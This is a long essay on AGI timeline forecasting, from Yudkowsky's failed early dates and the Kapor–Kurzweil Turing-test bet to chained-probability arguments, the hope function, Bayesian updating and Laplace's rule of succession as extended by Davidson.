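Yudkowsky later told readers in a notice on his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" with the same name, whose opinions he did not share. The notice covers *The Plan to Singularity* and the 2008 date, but not the range he gave in January 2002. Garfinkel also cites an essay suggesting that Yudkowsky still thought in 2005 that a very small team at the institute could create AGI.

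Garfinkel used this history to argue that people should not give special weight to Yudkowsky's more recent view that AI will almost certainly kill everyone. He listed the AGI dates, the claims made for Flare, and a 1999 prediction that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and probably lead to extinction. He thought these showed a tendency towards dramatic and overconfident forecasts, but he also called his examples cherry-picked and accepted that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better.

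Yudkowsky's defenders replied that it was unfair to hold him to opinions from around the age of 20, and one compared the nanotechnology prediction to an old school essay. They pointed out that the institute had called its dates "only a guess", and that AGI by 2020 had not been an absurd idea in 2000. They also gave him credit for admitting his mistake, because someone who learns from a mistake is less likely to repeat it. Garfinkel answered that few people go on to found an organisation and spend years acting on a school essay. Others added that a disavowed prediction still counts as part of a person's record.

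In a fictional dialogue from 2021, Yudkowsky objected to the idea that his youthful failure showed that nobody else could do better. He also joked that it was unreasonable to expect a probability distribution from him in 1999, when almost nobody was putting them on forecasts. This is a weak excuse, because *The Plan to Singularity* gives percentage ranges for the arrival of nanotechnology, and he also wrote there that "beliefs should be expressed in curves and probabilities, not scalars and certainties".

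One critic of Garfinkel's post argued that people who break new ground will always have a mixed record, and that Yudkowsky's value lay in seeing early which ideas mattered. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually original but thought the reliability of his probabilities was a separate question. Garfinkel later conceded that he had not done enough to show how much people should defer to Yudkowsky overall.

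The 2001 curve gives a rough idea of how much one miss should count. A well-calibrated forecaster who leaves 5 percent for dates after 2020 will see the event come after 2020 one time in twenty. Suppose an overconfident forecaster who leaves the same 5 percent sees this one time in four. The miss then multiplies the odds of overconfidence relative to good calibration by five. It should count for less if critics chose it from a long list of predictions because it failed, and for even less as a guide to what the same person believes twenty years later. It counts more heavily against the method, because feeling that you have found the design, combined with scheduling backwards from a deadline, could mislead anyone.

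## Missing understanding as grounds for a late date

Yudkowsky and Clemmensen thought they knew what the missing software was, but sceptics thought nobody did, and some expected that to remain true for generations. The sceptics argued that nobody knew how intelligence works, that software wasn't improving the way hardware was, and that human intelligence depends on having a body and a life. They also noticed that each advance in AI seemed to uncover a new obstacle.

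### Ignorance and difficulty

In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), a blog post about Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that we understand too little to expect human-level AI soon. People in his field can often state a problem clearly and know what would count as a solution, yet have no idea how to find one. He had learned to look for an easier question that somebody would have to answer first. Mathematicians eventually proved Fermat's Last Theorem, but for centuries even the greatest of them couldn't say anything useful about how far away a proof was. If forced to guess, Aaronson would have said human-level AI was "many more centuries or millennia" away, though he allowed for surprises.

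He also drew on his experience as a student programming robots to pass a ball. He thought AI was making plenty of exciting progress but still had a very long way to go, and he saw no reason why a field must be either failing or close to its final goal. His remaining reasons have less to do with the date. He suspected that a distant goal may be the wrong one, and he thought enough clever people were already working on the Singularity. He was also somewhat pessimistic because of the Doomsday argument, according to which our place among all the humans who will ever live suggests that humanity may not last long.

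Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was confusing his ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that it was far away. AI feels very hard to anyone who doesn't know how to build it, however close it is. Yudkowsky wrote that flight and atomic energy still looked fifty years off or impossible when they were five years off. Michael Vassar added that people had reached only a few goals through centuries of steady work, and essentially none through millennia of it.

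This is a good reply to anyone confident that AI will take centuries, but it applies equally to Yudkowsky's own earlier date of 2008. By this time he accepted that nobody could predict whether a breakthrough was near or far off. Forecasters who lack this understanding should spread their probability over a wide range of dates. Someone in 2008 who gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving within 300 years, with the same chance each year until it arrived, would still have had to give it about an 8 percent chance of arriving by 2045. If researchers had to answer many easier questions first, the chance would be lower in the early years, but an unexpected shortcut could raise it.

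Researchers in 2026 still can't fully explain how large language models arrive at their answers, so much of the understanding that Aaronson said was lacking is still missing. The models nevertheless write working programs and prove difficult theorems. Engineers designed the models' learning procedure but not the skills it produced, much as evolution produced human intelligence without understanding it. Ignorance of how intelligence works is therefore a weaker reason for a late date than it seemed in 2008. People can still argue about whether the same kind of training will supply the abilities that the models lack.

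### Lanier's "Great Shame"

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and a pioneer of virtual reality, agreed that hardware was improving exponentially. But in *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) called it the "Great Shame" of computer science that software hardly got better as computers got faster. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken about an hour to index its files so that he could search them, while his new, far more powerful laptop had to run overnight to do this.

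Part of his explanation is mathematical. In many tasks, doubling the data more than doubles the work. Suppose the new laptop was 100 times as fast as the old one, as ten years of doubling every 18 months would make it, and held 100 times as much data. If the work grew in proportion to the data, indexing would still take an hour. If the work grew with the data to the power of 1.5, there would be 1,000 times as much work, and indexing would take ten hours.

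Lanier also blamed disks, whose capacity had grown faster than their read speed, and the "brittleness" of software, which "breaks before it bends". Small incompatibilities between old and new code take more effort to repair as programs grow. If this continued, he expected a "planet of helpdesks", where almost everyone would be occupied with maintaining computers. He saw no evidence that Moore's law could overcome these problems without new and unforeseen ideas.

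Even people who disagreed with his conclusions accepted some of this. On the Extropians list, J. R. Molloy asked who would deny that software had failed to keep up with hardware. Michael Dertouzos had raised a similar doubt, writing that faster chips don't necessarily become smarter. In MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Kurzweil replied that machines were already getting smarter, and described talking to a German speaker through a program that translated what each of them said.

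In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", being so absorbed in today's difficulties that one misses the long-term trend. In 1985, biochemists had spent a year reading one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and many scoffed at a plan to finish within 15 years. At a constant pace it would have taken 10,000 years, but with the pace doubling every year it would take just over 13. One weakness of the comparison with AI is that biochemists knew how long the genome was and could work out what fraction they had read, while nobody could say what fraction of intelligence programmers had reproduced.

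Kurzweil's evidence about software was more direct. In 1985, a $5,000 speech-recognition program recognized 1,000 words, needed three hours of training and couldn't handle continuous speech. By 2001, a $50 program recognized 100,000 words, needed five minutes of training and could handle continuous speech. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the computing power for a given price doubled about every year.

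These figures help Kurzweil less than he thought. If programmers' productivity doubles every six years, they would be only about 25 times as productive in 2029 as in 2001. If writing an AGI by hand required them to be 1,000 times as productive, they wouldn't reach that level until about 2061. Kurzweil avoided this result by expecting the software to organise itself. He estimated that the human genome holds only 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word. He argued that it can still produce a brain with 100 trillion connections because most of the detail comes from random growth and learning.

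Lanier considered whether a neural network (a program that learns by adjusting the strength of many connections) might grow large enough to rewrite the system it runs on. He objected that whatever can change fast in a system usually can't change very much. Germs quickly adapt to new drugs, for example, but would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

Kurzweil has turned out to be mostly right on this question. The code that trains a language model is short compared with the billions of numbers it adjusts, and the extra computing power from better hardware has improved these models at tasks as different as translation and programming. But this progress also required new ideas, as Lanier had said it would. Brittleness remains a fair complaint, since a model that solves a hard problem can still fail at an easier one without warning.

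### Vinge's "Age of Failed Dreams"

Vinge had already worried that people might build the hardware but never learn to write the software. He described the consequences in a February 2007 talk to the Long Now Foundation, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*, although his own expectations hadn't changed.

In Vinge's scenario, the warning signs he had listed in 2005 appear, and Moore's law ends before reaching any physical limit because nobody can make good use of faster chips. He called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and imagined elderly nerds in 2040 asking where the Singularity was.

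Vinge then sketched three longer futures. In the first, countries return to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War and eventually destroy civilisation. In the second, humanity enters a long golden age with a smaller population and high living standards. In the third, civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. He concluded that people should build self-sufficient settlements in space, because humanity would have to get through a very long future without the help of superhuman intelligence.

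The talk is useful for forecasting because its scenario would have observable effects. If Vinge's pessimistic mechanism had been at work, demand for advanced chips should have weakened. Instead, companies have spent more and more on them because AI systems improve with more computing power. That is good evidence against this particular route to a late date, but hardware could still stall for other reasons, such as cost.

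### The bet between Kapor and Kurzweil

Mitchell Kapor thought that AI had never recovered from the failures that followed its early promise. Programs of the 1950s played checkers and proved theorems in geometry. In the 1980s, investors put money into expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, and lost much of it when the programs worked only in narrow, rigid domains. Kurzweil, by contrast, thought that AI always seems to have a new obstacle ahead because people stop calling a task AI once a computer can do it, and point to whatever computers can't do yet.

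The same history fits both descriptions. Computer chess, for example, can count as a success that people forgot to credit or as a skill that was never close to general intelligence. Two people can avoid this argument by agreeing on a test in advance, as Kapor and Kurzweil did in 2002.

In Kapor and Kurzweil's *Bet 1* (2002), the first of the Long Now Foundation's Long Bets, Kapor predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil bet that one would. In the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that Kapor co-founded, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

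Because Turing left many details open, Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out rules prepared in consultation with Kapor. Each man or his stand-in sits on a committee with a third member who holds a middle position. The committee chooses three judges and three human competitors, whose intelligence no technology may have enhanced. Each judge chats with the computer and all three humans for two hours apiece, so one trial involves 24 hours of conversation. All four candidates may invent their life stories. The computer has to meet two conditions:

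- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three humans.

Kurzweil wins if a computer does this before the end of 2029. Even a computer that the judges couldn't distinguish from a person might fail. If they ranked the four candidates at random, the computer would meet the ranking condition 56 percent of the time. The rules call for at least three trials in each session but don't specify how many the computer must pass. Over three trials, such a computer would meet the ranking condition at least once 92 percent of the time, but all three times only 18 percent of the time. The committee could therefore greatly influence the outcome when it settles the detailed procedure.

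Kapor's central argument was that people learn mainly from experience. We know what it is like to have a body, to smell and taste things, and to feel emotions that shape what we can think. Most of this knowledge is tacit, meaning nobody has put it into words, so a computer can't get it from books. It might win at *Jeopardy!* by recalling facts, but a smart judge would expose it by asking about ordinary human life. Kapor also doubted that the brain is a kind of computer, since scientists have always compared it to the technology of their day, including the telephone switchboard.

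Kurzweil agreed that the test was hard, and thought that a machine would need fully human intelligence to pass a properly designed version, because no set of tricks would be enough. He expected ordinary chips to match the brain's computing power, about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, before 2020. He expected the software to come from studying the brain, and scientists had already modelled about two dozen of its several hundred regions. He also argued that an AI could have a virtual body, and that emotion, however complex, is still something the brain does. Once an AI had learned basic language, it could read everything people had written.

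### Five minutes and two hours

Kurzweil expected a long period of dubious claims before a computer really passed the Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he rejected one such claim about Eugene Goostman, a chatbot presented as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, and posted a transcript to show the chatbot's weaknesses.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) provides better evidence. Participants chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was human. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 percent of the time when the researchers had told it to adopt a humanlike persona. They chose GPT-4o, which had no such instructions, only 21 percent of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. The persona was an introverted young person who used slang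 and knew internet culture, so part of GPT-4.5's success came from a character that suited a short chat.

In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) removed the time limit, and only one participant in 37 games mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the human. This casts doubt on the five-minute format, but GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, so the experiment can't separate the effect of time from the effect of the model. Temtsin and colleagues also describe a 15-minute replication of the earlier study, in which participants correctly identified GPT-5 with a persona in only 41 percent of games. So extra time, at least up to 15 minutes, didn't restore the judges' advantage.

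None of these tests meets the terms of the bet, which is still open. The judges will have two hours with each candidate, whereas participants in the five-minute test had about two and a half minutes for each of two candidates. Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, is a question on the forecasting site Metaculus that uses the terms of the bet. Its 525 forecasters together gave Kurzweil an 85 percent chance of winning.

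Passing the Turing test may not settle what Kapor and Kurzweil were arguing about. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) distinguishes three views people hold about language models: that they have passed and are therefore intelligent, that they have passed without being intelligent, and that they haven't passed. Lanier gave a reason in 2000 to doubt that passing shows intelligence. When a judge can't tell a computer from a person, the computer may have become smarter, or the person may have lowered their standards to suit it.

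Still, the results count against Kapor's claim about tacit knowledge. Language models have never tasted food or been embarrassed, but people have written so much about such experiences that the models can discuss them convincingly. They learned to do this largely from text, which Kurzweil expected and Kapor thought impossible. It is unclear whether a skilled judge could still identify them as machines over two hours. It is also unclear whether an AI needs a body to do physical work well, but this matters little if AGI is defined by cognitive tasks.

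### Multiplying the steps

Kurzweil may win the bet even though engineers didn't build language models by copying the brain region by region. Yudkowsky had warned against adding this kind of detail to a forecast in a 2006 message to SL4. A forecast that people will build AI by copying the brain can't be more probable than a forecast that they will build it by any method, because the narrower forecast adds a condition. People often get this wrong. In a 1983 study he cited, one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in diplomatic relations with the United States, and another group estimated the probability of such a break for any reason. The first group gave the higher probability.

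Sceptics can use the same rule to argue for a late date. If AGI requires several steps, its probability is the product of each step's probability given that the earlier steps succeeded. For two steps, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A), where P(B | A) is the probability of B given A.

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen applied this to the Singularity in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*. He called human-level AI within 100 years A, its rapid improvement of its own intelligence B, and a complete transformation of the world C. If C requires B and B requires A, then

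p(C) = p(C | B) × p(B | A) × p(A).

Nielsen thought a reasonable person could put p(A) and p(B | A) anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, and p(C | B) from 0.2 to 0.9. A value of 0.01 or 0.99 for human-level AI would require an understanding of thought that nobody had. Multiplying the lowest values gives a 0.2 percent chance of the Singularity, and the highest give 73 percent. Narrower ranges for a moderate person gave roughly 1 to 50 percent. Only p(A) concerns the arrival of AGI, so someone could accept the 0.2 percent result and still give AGI a 10 percent chance within a century.

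A commenter objected that Nielsen's result depended on how many steps he listed, and that adding one between B and C, such as the machines caring about the physical world at all, would lower the product. Nielsen replied, correctly, that splitting a step changes nothing, because the two new probabilities must multiply to the old one. But the objection does apply to how people estimate, since someone who gives every uncertain step a range of 0.2 to 0.9 will get a lower answer each time they split one.

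Another commenter pointed out that the world might change enormously without B, because people could copy human-level AIs as easily as other software. Suppose p(A) and p(B | A) are both 0.5 and p(C | B) is 0.6, so their product is 15 percent. If human-level AI that doesn't rapidly improve itself would transform the world 40 percent of the time, this second route adds 10 percentage points.

### Ten steps at 80 percent

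A sceptic might list ten things that must happen before AGI arrives and give each an 80 percent chance. Each estimate sounds optimistic, but the chance that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. At 90 percent each it is 35 percent, and at 70 percent it is under 3 percent. The sceptic's answer is correct if all ten steps are necessary and each 80 percent estimate assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

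Estimates often ignore that success at one step makes success at later steps more likely. Suppose AGI requires ten steps and is equally likely to be easy, with a 95 percent chance of success at each step, or hard, with a 65 percent chance at each. Considered alone, each step has an 80 percent chance, and multiplying ten of these together gives 11 percent. But the chance that all ten succeed is the average of 0.95¹⁰ and 0.65¹⁰, which is 31 percent. Success at the first nine steps would be strong evidence that AGI is easy, which would raise the chance of success at the tenth to 94 percent.

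Alternative routes also raise the overall probability. If each of the ten steps has a backup that works half the time when the main approach fails, each step's chance of success rises from 80 to 90 percent, and the chance that all ten succeed rises from 11 to 35 percent.

A further problem arises when success in one area can make up for failure in another. Suppose that progress depends on five independent factors and that AGI arrives if their total is above average. If each factor varies symmetrically around its average, this happens about half the time. If AGI instead required all five to be above average, the chance would be only 1 in 32. For example, a more efficient algorithm can make up for having fewer or slower chips.

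### The ten steps to transformative AGI

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) makes the most detailed argument of this kind. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at a drug company and Ted Sanders worked at OpenAI. They submitted the paper to a contest whose judges had put the probability of AGI by 2043 between about 10 and 45 percent. They set a high bar by defining transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less and on a large scale.

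| Step, given the steps before it | Probability by 2043 |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| People invent cheap, good robots and build them in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% |
| Human regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
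| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low number, and said they had tried not to overlook parallel routes or use probabilities that weren't properly conditional. They kept the steps general enough to cover many designs. They also assumed that a world on course for AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's world, but would face a higher risk of war and regulation.

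This answers part of the objection about conditional probabilities, but the timing of each step matters as well as its success. A war that delays AGI by ten years prevents its arrival by 2043 only if AGI would otherwise have arrived after 2033. Someone who expects the algorithms early should therefore give war, regulation and depressions much less weight. The first three steps also overlap, since a better algorithm may both learn faster and cost less to run.

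The 16 percent for cost lowers the total the most, and it depends heavily on the estimate of how much computation the brain performs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, at least a thousand times Bostrom's high estimate from 1998. They allowed for AGI needing 10,000 times less or more than that. A forecaster who starts from Bostrom's range would give cheap AGI a considerably higher probability.

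"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% Likely" gives better than even odds to its first step, the only one that is mainly about whether anyone knows how to build AGI. Leaving that step out raises the overall probability only to 0.7 percent. The paper's late date comes mostly from the cost of running AI, the speed at which it learns, robots, factories and politics, most of which Aaronson and Kapor had barely discussed.

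The probability also depends heavily on the definition of AGI. Without the requirements for low cost, robots and mass production, the other seven figures multiply to about 9 percent, more than twenty times the original result. This is only a rough guide, because the remaining figures were conditional on the omitted steps, but it is closer to the probability that AGI exists somewhere, at any price. In 2026, people can reasonably disagree about how soon AI will learn a new job as quickly as a person does, or do physical work cheaply. Someone can expect both to take a long time and still think that AI able to do nearly all cognitive work is close.

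## What years without arrival should teach

On any definition strict enough to exclude the AI systems of 2026, AGI has not arrived in the quarter of a century since people argued about it around 2000. Critics often conclude from such a wait that AGI will never come, while enthusiasts may feel that it must be close by now. Both can be partly right, because a long search without success should make people less confident that it will ever succeed, but it can also raise the chance of success on the next attempt.

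### The hope function

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, explained this with the example of a lost letter. An assistant puts 80 percent of letters in a desk with eight drawers and leaves the other 20 percent somewhere else. A letter in the desk is equally likely to be in any drawer. You open the drawers one at a time and have found nothing so far. How likely is it now that the letter is in the desk, and how likely is it to be in the next drawer?

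One student found an easy way to work this out by imagining two extra drawers that stand for "somewhere else". The letter is then equally likely to be in any of ten drawers, eight of which are in the desk. After four empty drawers, six remain, and four of them are in the desk. The chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 80 to 67 percent, while the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10 to 17 percent. After seven empty drawers, both chances are one in three.

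In general, let L be the initial probability that the thing is in one of n equally likely places. The probability that it is there but not in the first i places is L(n − i)/n, and the probability of finding nothing in the first i places is 1 − iL/n. Dividing the first by the second gives the chance that it is there at all:

L(n − i) / (n − iL).

Dividing again by the n − i places that remain gives the chance that it is in the next one:

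L / (n − iL).

As i grows, the first result, which is the hope function for the long run, falls, while the second, the hope function for the next step, rises.

Each year without AGI is like an empty drawer. Suppose a forecaster in 2000 is 90 percent sure that AGI is possible and, if it is, thinks it is equally likely to arrive in any year from 2000 to 2100. After 26 years without AGI, the chance that it will ever arrive is 0.9 × 74 / (100 − 23.4), or about 87 percent. The chance that it will arrive within the next decade has risen from 9 percent in 2000 to 10 × 0.9 / 76.6, or about 12 percent.

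People sometimes feel both effects without calculating them. A geneticist told Falk and colleagues about a morning when his dean had said he might phone between ten and eleven. The geneticist was putting flies to sleep with ether, one bottle at a time, and an interruption would have let them wake up and fly away. By half past ten he thought the dean was less likely to call at all, but he was more nervous about starting each new bottle, and both reactions were correct.

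Most people do worse when they have to reason it out. Of 61 students, 35 saw that the long-run chance falls, 27 saw that the chance for the next step rises, and only 12 saw both. Nobody who had to give numbers got them all right. Many left the long-run chance at 80 percent however many drawers were empty. Others kept the chance for each drawer at 10 percent and subtracted 10 points from the long-run chance for each empty one. A picture of the desk with two extra, locked drawers helped a lot, but the students who solved that version couldn't apply the method to a tourist waiting for a late-night bus, which is closer to waiting for AGI.

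Forecasters can make the same two mistakes. In 2026, one who never updates still gives AGI a 90 percent chance. One who subtracts 0.9 points for every year without AGI is down to 67 percent, which is 20 points too low. The second mistake resembles a common complaint, described by a commenter in *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?*, that AI's supporters were wrong about the 1900s and it is pathetic that they still believe in it. The commenter answered that a missed date should only slightly weaken the belief that AI is possible, unless people had been very confident that it would come early.

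### How fast hope falls

The same thread includes calculations for several other ways of spreading the probability across arrival dates. The table shows the chance that AGI will ever arrive if it hasn't by a given year, starting from 90 percent in each case.

| If AGI is possible, its date follows | Not by 2030 | Not by 2050 | Not by 2070 | Not by 2099 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An even spread over 2000–2100 | 86% | 82% | 73% | 8% |
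| A bell curve around 2050, about two-thirds of it within 10 years of the centre | 90% | 82% | 17% | Under 0.1% |
| A bell curve around 2050, about two-thirds of it within 17 years of the centre | 89% | 82% | 52% | 2% |
| A constant yearly chance, with an average wait of 50 years | 83% | 77% | 69% | 55% |
| Five steps in sequence, each taking 10 years on average | 88% | 80% | 61% | 22% |

The first three rows match for 2050 because each gives AGI, if it is possible, a 50% chance of arriving before then. They differ sharply for 2070. The narrow bell curve puts nearly all of its probability before that date, so if AGI still hasn't arrived, the best remaining explanation is that it is impossible. With a constant yearly chance, AGI is never overdue, so the belief that it is possible declines slowly.

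Belief falls faster with five steps than with one, which surprised commenters. One of them suggested the law of large numbers as the reason, which was close, though another said that law had nothing to do with it. With several steps, a delay in one tends to be offset by good luck in another, so the total varies less. The wait for a single step with an average of 50 years typically varies by 50 years, but the wait for five steps averaging 10 years each varies by only about 22. A wait of 99 years is therefore much less likely with five steps.

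This assumes that the forecaster knows how long a step takes on average. But a long wait might just mean the steps are harder than expected. In that case, the forecaster should move the dates later instead of putting all the lost probability on "never".

The chance for the next decade doesn't always rise either. With five steps, it starts at 0.3 percent in 2000, reaches about 28 percent in the 2050s and falls to 21 percent by 2080. With a constant yearly chance, it falls steadily from 16 percent in 2000 to 12 percent in 2070, because each year without AGI strengthens the suspicion that AGI is impossible and nothing offsets this. It rises to the end only with the even spread, because the remaining possible dates fall within fewer and fewer years. Anyone who chooses an even spread should therefore have a reason to believe in its end date.

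### Dates that keep moving

A forecaster can move a date later every year without having made any mistake, although people like to mock a technology that is always 30 years away. Suppose AGI has a constant 2 percent chance of arriving each year. The chance of getting through 35 years without it is 0.98³⁵, or 49 percent, so the median arrival date is always about 35 years off. Someone who holds this view says 2035 when asked in 2000 and 2061 when asked in 2026, without having changed their mind. In 2000, they would have put the chance of 26 years without AGI at 59 percent.

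Each year that passes without AGI rules out the earliest remaining dates, so every forecaster has to move their median later. How fast it moves depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't already. If the probability is spread evenly over the century, leaving aside the chance that AGI is impossible, the median moves half a year later for every year that passes, from 2050 in 2000 to 2063 in 2026. If the hazard rate is constant, the median moves a full year later each year.

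Another forecaster might say in 2000 that AGI has a 90 percent chance of arriving within ten years, then repeat the forecast in 2010 and 2020. The predicted date moves ten years later each decade, just as it does for the forecaster with the 2 percent annual hazard. But two decades without AGI had only a 1 percent chance under the 90 percent forecast, compared with 67 percent under the 2 percent hazard. After the first decade without AGI, the forecaster should have suspected that the chance per decade was far below 90 percent, and after the second this was hard to deny.

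To judge a predicted date that keeps moving later, we therefore need to know how likely the old forecast made the years without arrival. We can't work this out from a single year, because someone who predicted "about 2035" might have expected a 41 percent chance of arrival by 2026 or almost none.

A late date also protects the forecaster from looking foolish. In the October 2001 thread where Clemmensen had given 2006, Leitl joked that people who chose 2040 or 2050 could escape embarrassment in an old people's home or in "the dewar", the flask that holds a frozen cryonics patient. Yudkowsky thought the point was important because some people can't bear to look foolish. He made a forecast that could be checked within his lifetime, and it turned out to be wrong.

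### Testing the 2001 curve

The curve that Yudkowsky described in his reply to Clemmensen left about 5 percent of the probability for the time after 2020, including never.

Suppose a rival model put 90 percent of its probability after 2020, compared with the narrow curve's 5 percent. When 2020 ended without a Singularity, the odds between the two models shifted by a factor of 90 / 5 = 18 in the rival's favor, by Bayes' rule. Someone who considered them equally plausible in 2001 should now give the narrow curve about 1 chance in 19. Even someone who was 95 percent sure of the curve, and gave the rival the other 5 percent, should now be almost evenly divided, at 51 to 49 in the curve's favor.

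The factor depends a little on how one reads his phrase "below 5%", which could refer to the height of the curve rather than the probability beyond it. But the next day he put nine-tenths of the probability between 2005 and 2020. That left at most one-tenth for later years, so the factor against the narrow curve is still at least 9 to 1.

This result counts against the narrow curve but is weak evidence about how late AGI will be. Leitl thought the most likely time was slightly after 2020. If he left half his probability for later dates, the result favors the rival over him by only 1.8 to 1, which is hardly enough to change anyone's mind. Two forecasters who expected AGI around 2040 and around 2400 would both have been nearly certain that 2020 would end without it, so the years without AGI give almost no reason to prefer one forecast to the other. For the same reason, the failure of Yudkowsky's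 2008 forecast is almost no evidence for Aaronson's estimate of centuries over Kurzweil's of 2029.

### Revisions nobody can foresee

Forecasters shouldn't push back their median date for AGI now just because they know it will move back as they wait. It will move back only if AGI doesn't arrive first.

The general rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. For any claim A and any evidence E that might turn up,

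P(A) = P(E) × P(A | E) + P(not E) × P(A | not E).

Today's probability equals the average of the probabilities a person might hold later, each weighted by how likely the person is to hold it. A person can expect to change their mind, but the possible rises and falls, weighted the same way, must cancel out.

The forecaster who starts out 90 percent sure that AGI is possible gives it a 23.4 percent chance of arriving in the first 26 years, which would raise that belief to 100 percent. There is a 76.6 percent chance that it doesn't arrive, which would lower the belief to 87 percent. Weighted by their probabilities, the two results average 90 percent, the starting belief. Non-arrival is about three times as likely as arrival, but it changes the belief by only 3 percentage points, compared with 10 for arrival.

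The opening question of the LessWrong thread assumed that the estimate for the next ten years would keep rising for a while. That is consistent with this rule, because "the next ten years" means a different decade each time. It would be a contradiction to expect the estimate for a fixed date to keep rising. Someone who is sure that by 2030 they will think arrival by 2050 more likely than they do now already has a reason to raise their estimate, and should do so today.

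In 2001, Clemmensen noticed that newer mainstream projections placed the Singularity earlier than older ones had. An observer who trusted those projections and expected the dates to keep getting earlier should have adopted an earlier date at once. But someone could expect the same trend without trusting the projections, for example because they suspected that early dates were becoming fashionable, in which case the projections would be a poor guide.

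### Laplace's rule of succession

All these calculations start from a curve the forecaster has to choose. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule that seems to avoid the choice. He imagined someone who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen every day so far, and asked how likely it is to rise tomorrow.

Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p, and started by considering every value of p from 0 to 1 equally plausible. For AGI, a trial might be a year of research, and so far every trial has failed. A given value of p makes n failures in a row happen with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so large values lose plausibility quickly. The average of p after n failures, which is also the chance that the next trial succeeds, is

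∫₀¹ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 / (n + 2).

*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, applied this rule to AGI before explaining what was wrong with it. The field of AI research began with a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so 64 years had passed without AGI by the end of 2020. The rule therefore gave a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year. The chance that the next 16 years would all pass without AGI was 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81. That left about a 20 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

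Laplace's rule gives different answers depending on how long a trial lasts, and nothing about AI research makes one length the right one. Before any failures, the rule gives k trials a k / (k + 1) chance of at least one success. The chance of AGI in the first ten years of research would therefore have been 83 percent with two-year trials, 91 percent with one-year trials and 99 percent with one-month trials.

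By 2020 the choice of unit made little difference. All three units give about a 20 percent chance of AGI in the following 16 years, because hundreds of failed months count for about as much as dozens of failed years. But this agreement doesn't make the 20 percent reliable. With yearly trials, the rule still gives the researchers at Dartmouth an even chance of building AGI in their first year. The estimate falls only as trials fail, and the rule doesn't take into account that ambitious research usually takes a long time.

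Davidson compared this with guessing that a month-old building will stand for about another month. Issawiki's *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines* objected that we have seen many other buildings, and that the guess would be reasonable, though wrong, for someone who had never seen one. The objection is right about buildings, but it supports Davidson more than it undermines him, because we have also seen many other research projects and a forecast for AGI should use them.

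### Davidson's repair

Davidson kept Laplace's method and replaced its hidden assumptions with four inputs that the forecaster has to choose:

- The first-trial probability is the chance that the very first trial succeeds. Laplace's rule sets it at one half.
- The number of virtual successes controls how firmly the forecaster holds that first estimate. It works as if some trials had already succeeded before the real ones began. Laplace's rule uses one.
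- The start date is when trials begin to count.
- The trial definition is the amount of time, research or computing that makes up one trial.

If the first-trial probability is 1/γ and there are α virtual successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures is

1 / (γ + n/α).

With γ = 2 and α = 1, this is Laplace's rule again. The next table uses one virtual success, yearly trials and a start in 1956.

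| First-trial probability | Chance for the next year after 64 failures | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 in 66 | 20% |
| 1 in 50 | 1 in 114 | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 164 | 9% |
| 1 in 300 | 1 in 364 | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,064 | 1.5% |

The same 64 failures cut Laplace's estimate to one thirty-third of its original size but lower a starting estimate of 1 in 1,000 by only 6 percent. People who always thought AGI would take centuries have learned almost nothing from the years without it, because they didn't expect it in those years. So the failures since 1956 can't by themselves justify a very low probability. Davidson concluded that anyone who used this kind of evidence to put the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5 percent was relying on a belief about its difficulty that they could have held before the research began.

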